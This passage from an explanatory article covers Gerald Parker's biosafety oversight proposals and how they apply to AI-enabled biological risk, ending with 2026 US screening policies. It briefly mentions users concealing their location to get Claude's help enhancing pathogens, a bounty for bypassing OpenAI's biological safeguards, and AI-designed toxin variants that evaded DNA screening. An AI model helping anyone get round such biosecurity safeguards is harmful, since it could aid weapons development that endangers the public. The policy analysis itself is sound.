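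The bill would stop an agency from approving its own risky grants, which was the conflict of interest that troubled Parker most. Paul said it would not ban gain-of-function research. A board would also be quicker to set up than a new regulator, but the bill would not cover privately funded work. Paul also told the committee that, according to Redfield, the law might have prevented the COVID-19 pandemic. That could be true only if the virus came from research that depended on American money, which nobody has established.

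Much would depend on the bill's definition of high-risk research. Wolinetz told the committee that "high risk" was a poor basis for a law, because scientists use the phrase for many kinds of work, including promising but uncertain projects and the first trials of a drug in people. The definition could be loose enough to send harmless studies to the board or tight enough to miss dangerous ones. NSABB had the same problem with its own wording.

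The 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Paul introduced a new version in March. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will also lapse.

### The 2025 White House post

Many news outlets described Parker as the head of the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which Congress created in a 2022 law. CBS News had reported that he was selected for the job. Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, says the appointment never took effect and that Parker was senior director for biosecurity on the National Security Council staff.

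The two accounts can both be right, because officials can select someone who never formally takes up the job. Think Global Health directly covers what happened after the selection, so its account is the better guide to Parker's title. He most likely held the security council post and never formally ran OPPR. If so, his arrival did not give OPPR a director. Neither job carried the regulatory powers he wanted for an independent authority.

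On May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and in countries without adequate oversight. It also directed them to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, with more independent oversight and stronger enforcement. Scientists and institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

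Several of these measures resemble proposals in Parker's testimony. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for any legislation needed. Parker was working on biosecurity in the White House at the time, but the resemblance alone doesn't show how much of the order he wrote. The domestic suspension was closer to Redfield's moratorium than to anything Parker had asked Congress for. The order brought back the term "gain of function", which Parker had long blamed for confusing the debate.

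Parker resigned in July 2025, less than three months after the order. The government had not issued a replacement policy when the deadline passed in early September. An executive order can tell agencies what to fund, but a later president can revoke it, and it cannot by itself bind a laboratory that takes no federal money. Parker had asked Congress to fix these weaknesses.

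## What has Parker said about AI and biological risk?

Parker has said little about AI in public. His known statements are a short remark at a Capitol Hill event in 2023 and a passage in the 2025 white paper that proposed the independent authority. He did not mention AI in his written testimony to the Senate in 2024. His proposals for laboratories are still relevant to AI risk, because someone has to build a computer-designed pathogen before it can infect anyone.

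### Two ways AI could raise the risk

Concerns about AI and biological risk usually involve two kinds of software. A chatbot can answer a beginner's questions, explain a procedure and help work out why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is an AI model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological structures. It is mainly useful to people who already know the field.

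Chatbots could therefore enable more people to cause harm, while design tools could increase the harm an expert could do. The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), signed by scientists, AI researchers and security specialists, describes these effects as lowering barriers and raising the ceiling. The signatories thought that, without enough safeguards, AI might within a few years help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature, though they called the timing uncertain.

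They also warned that AI could weaken existing defenses, for example by helping a pathogen resist treatment or escape detection. A beginner could combine the two routes by using an AI agent, which carries out a series of tasks on its own, to operate tools that now require an expert.

### Parker's statements

On July 25, 2023, while he chaired NSABB, Parker spoke at an event for Congress held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization. He and the other speaker, the science policy consultant Sarah Carter, discussed the risks of AI-enabled design tools. According to NTI's paraphrase, Parker said that dual-use technologies, including AI, were developing too fast for oversight to be effective without impeding innovation.

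The paraphrase does not show which AI systems worried Parker or what he wanted done about them. Most of his talk covered the history of dual-use policy, and the urgent step he asked for was to carry out the board's 2023 recommendations. Carter discussed the technologies, including ChatGPT, laboratory robots and DNA synthesis.

A year later Parker gave the Senate 21 pages of written testimony without mentioning AI. He came closest when he warned that advanced capabilities were "increasingly accessible to individuals around the world" who might want to cause harm, which could describe chatbots but also cheaper DNA synthesis and gene editing. He also asked Congress to write into law the government's rules for nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA suppliers check what customers order and who is ordering it. Screening has since become the main US safeguard against AI-designed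 pathogens.

In April 2024, Parker's institute joined three other organizations in commenting on a federal commission's options for AI and biotechnology policy. The comment, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), gives the views of the four organizations, so it is weak evidence of what Parker himself thought.

In the January 2025 white paper, Snyder and colleagues, including Parker, warn that chatbots may give step-by-step instructions to people who lack the training now needed to make a synthetic virus. They also say that current design tools may let users create substitutes for regulated toxins that work the same way but get past a DNA supplier's checks. They add that AI may help people develop more dangerous biological agents in the future.

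This passage is only a paragraph long and relies on other people's research, including an NTI report that Carter co-wrote, but its context makes the warning more convincing. Since 2000, major biotechnology advances have taken about five years on average to go from discovery to wide commercial availability. Contract research companies run experiments for paying clients, and automated "cloud laboratories" take instructions over the internet without consistent security standards. A beginner with good advice from a chatbot would still lack equipment and practical skill, but these companies and laboratories could supply some of both.

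Parker appears to have made no public statement on AI during his months at the White House in 2025 or since. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which has listed him as an ex officio member, held a meeting on AI and biological weapons in June 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Pandora’s prompt* (2026) does not include him among the announced speakers. The next month, the commission made AI one of its technology priorities in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which called for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, tests of AI models and screening that can adapt to new threats. Parker may or may not share the commission's positions.

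### What his oversight ideas imply for AI

Parker has not explained in any detail how his oversight proposals would apply to AI, so their implications for it must be inferred. The most relevant proposal is to judge research by its likely outcome instead of by a list of pathogens. Parker praised the 2024 policy for making clear that what matters is the pathogen an experiment produces, whether or not the experiment started with a human pathogen.

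Suppose a company uses a design tool to write the genome of a new virus, and a federally funded laboratory proposes to build it. No list would include the virus, but under an outcome test the proposal would still go to review if scientists expected the virus to spread widely and cause serious disease.

That expectation would be hard to form, because virologists had told NSABB that they struggle to predict how well a virus will spread among people. A virus with no close natural relative would be even harder to predict. The pandemic definition also covers only pathogens that spread, so it would exclude a designed toxin, the white paper's example, however poisonous. Such a toxin would not be on the lists of known toxins either.

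NSABB's plan also did not require review of computer-based research, so mandatory review would have begun only when someone proposed to build the virus, after it had been designed. That exempted a lot of harmless computer work from review. But people can copy a design file, and whoever receives it may not need a federal grant to build the virus.

Rules attached to grants would not cover a private company that trains a biological model with its own money, or a private laboratory that builds what the model designs. Parker's proposed independent authority would cover the laboratory but probably not the company. The white paper's summary of its recommendations gives the authority power over laboratories and DNA suppliers but puts no duties on AI developers. However, the authority's staff would study new technologies and suggest changes to its rules, so it could address AI later.

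Parker's complaint about conflicts of interest also applies to AI companies, which test their own models for dangerous biological abilities and decide which safeguards are good enough, much as funding agencies help judge the research they pay for. By Parker's reasoning, someone independent should check the companies' work. Anthropic itself proposed in June 2026 that leading developers answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

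### How much does AI help?

Scharfman and Strahle (2026) write in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI models now beat experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, citing an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. In an earlier study by SecureBio and others, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting complex procedures, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security.

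These results support the white paper's warning about chatbots, since troubleshooting is one of the skills a beginner lacks. But the tests measure the quality of the advice and do not show how often a beginner would succeed with it, since they would still have to do the work by hand.

Design tools have made progress too. In August 2026 *Science* published work in which researchers successfully used AI to engineer new viruses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). These viruses infect bacteria, whereas a pandemic virus would have to infect people, spread between them and get past their immune defenses. Even so, the result makes it harder to dismiss AI-designed viruses as a purely theoretical danger.

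The white paper's warning about screening also has direct support. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers described using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing checks missed, and then patching the gaps. Because these versions were digital, the work is stronger evidence of the checks' weakness than of whether the toxins would have been harmful.

Evidence about misuse is thinner. Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The Congressional Research Service adds that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. The cases show that people can get around a company's controls, but not that AI turns beginners into capable attackers.

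Skeptics put more weight on the steps that come after design. A reading guide from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarizes one such argument. According to this argument, AI can lower some barriers, but the biggest practical obstacles are testing a weapon in the real world and delivering it, so governments should concentrate on a few capable and motivated states.

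This is a good argument about most biological weapons. It is weaker for a pathogen that could start a pandemic, because such a pathogen would spread by itself after the first infections. An attacker would still have trouble knowing beforehand whether a new virus would work.

Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy think tank, also told reporters that "the ultimate fears are a ways out". She saw the delay as time to prepare. That time may be limited because companies are trying to automate laboratories, which could remove some of the physical work that now hinders attackers.

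### What US policy covers

For now, the physical work is an obstacle, and the two policies the White House issued in 2026 both apply at that stage. The first, a research policy that President Trump's May 2025 order had called for, came out in July 2026, about ten months late. It stops federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States and for some research abroad.

The policy applies when scientists propose to make or modify a dangerous pathogen, even if the design came from a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that it does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. NSABB drew a similar line in 2023. The White House science office will also convene an interagency group to monitor developments in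 AI and biology.

The second policy covers synthesis screening. A supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. When Parker and Carter spoke in 2023, no national government required this by law. The Biden administration issued a framework in 2024, but according to the white paper, suppliers vouched for their own compliance and nobody verified it. Trump ordered a revision, which was due in August 2025 but came more than a year late.

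AI companies were among those pushing for a stronger rule. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined scientists and other executives in asking Congress to make screening mandatory. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

The White House issued the new rules, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA and RNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and tests for suppliers.

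Certification should improve on letting suppliers vouch for themselves, and the white paper had also recommended covering benchtop machines. But the policy is not the law that Parker asked for in 2024. It binds buyers through their federal funding, so a private laboratory without such funding can still use an uncertified supplier. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of AI models or design tools.

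Much now depends on NIST's standards. NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect dangerous sequences designed by AI. Checking customers is a useful second defense, since a supplier can turn away a suspicious buyer even if it doesn't recognize the sequence as dangerous.

AI developers mostly follow their own rules. The leading American companies block questions about risky biological research and give more capable systems only to trusted partners. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to people who find a general way around its biological safeguards. Strict safeguards have drawbacks, and Anthropic loosened its own in August 2026 after researchers complained. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI reported that leading Chinese models, which anyone can obtain for free, lack comparable protections. Rules for American developers alone would not cover those models, which is a good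 reason to screen DNA orders as well.

The White House's biosecurity team had as many as 30 people at the end of the Biden administration, but former officials say that at times after Trump's return, nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. A White House official said the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". A small staff would struggle to provide the coordination that Parker had asked for from the White House in 2022.
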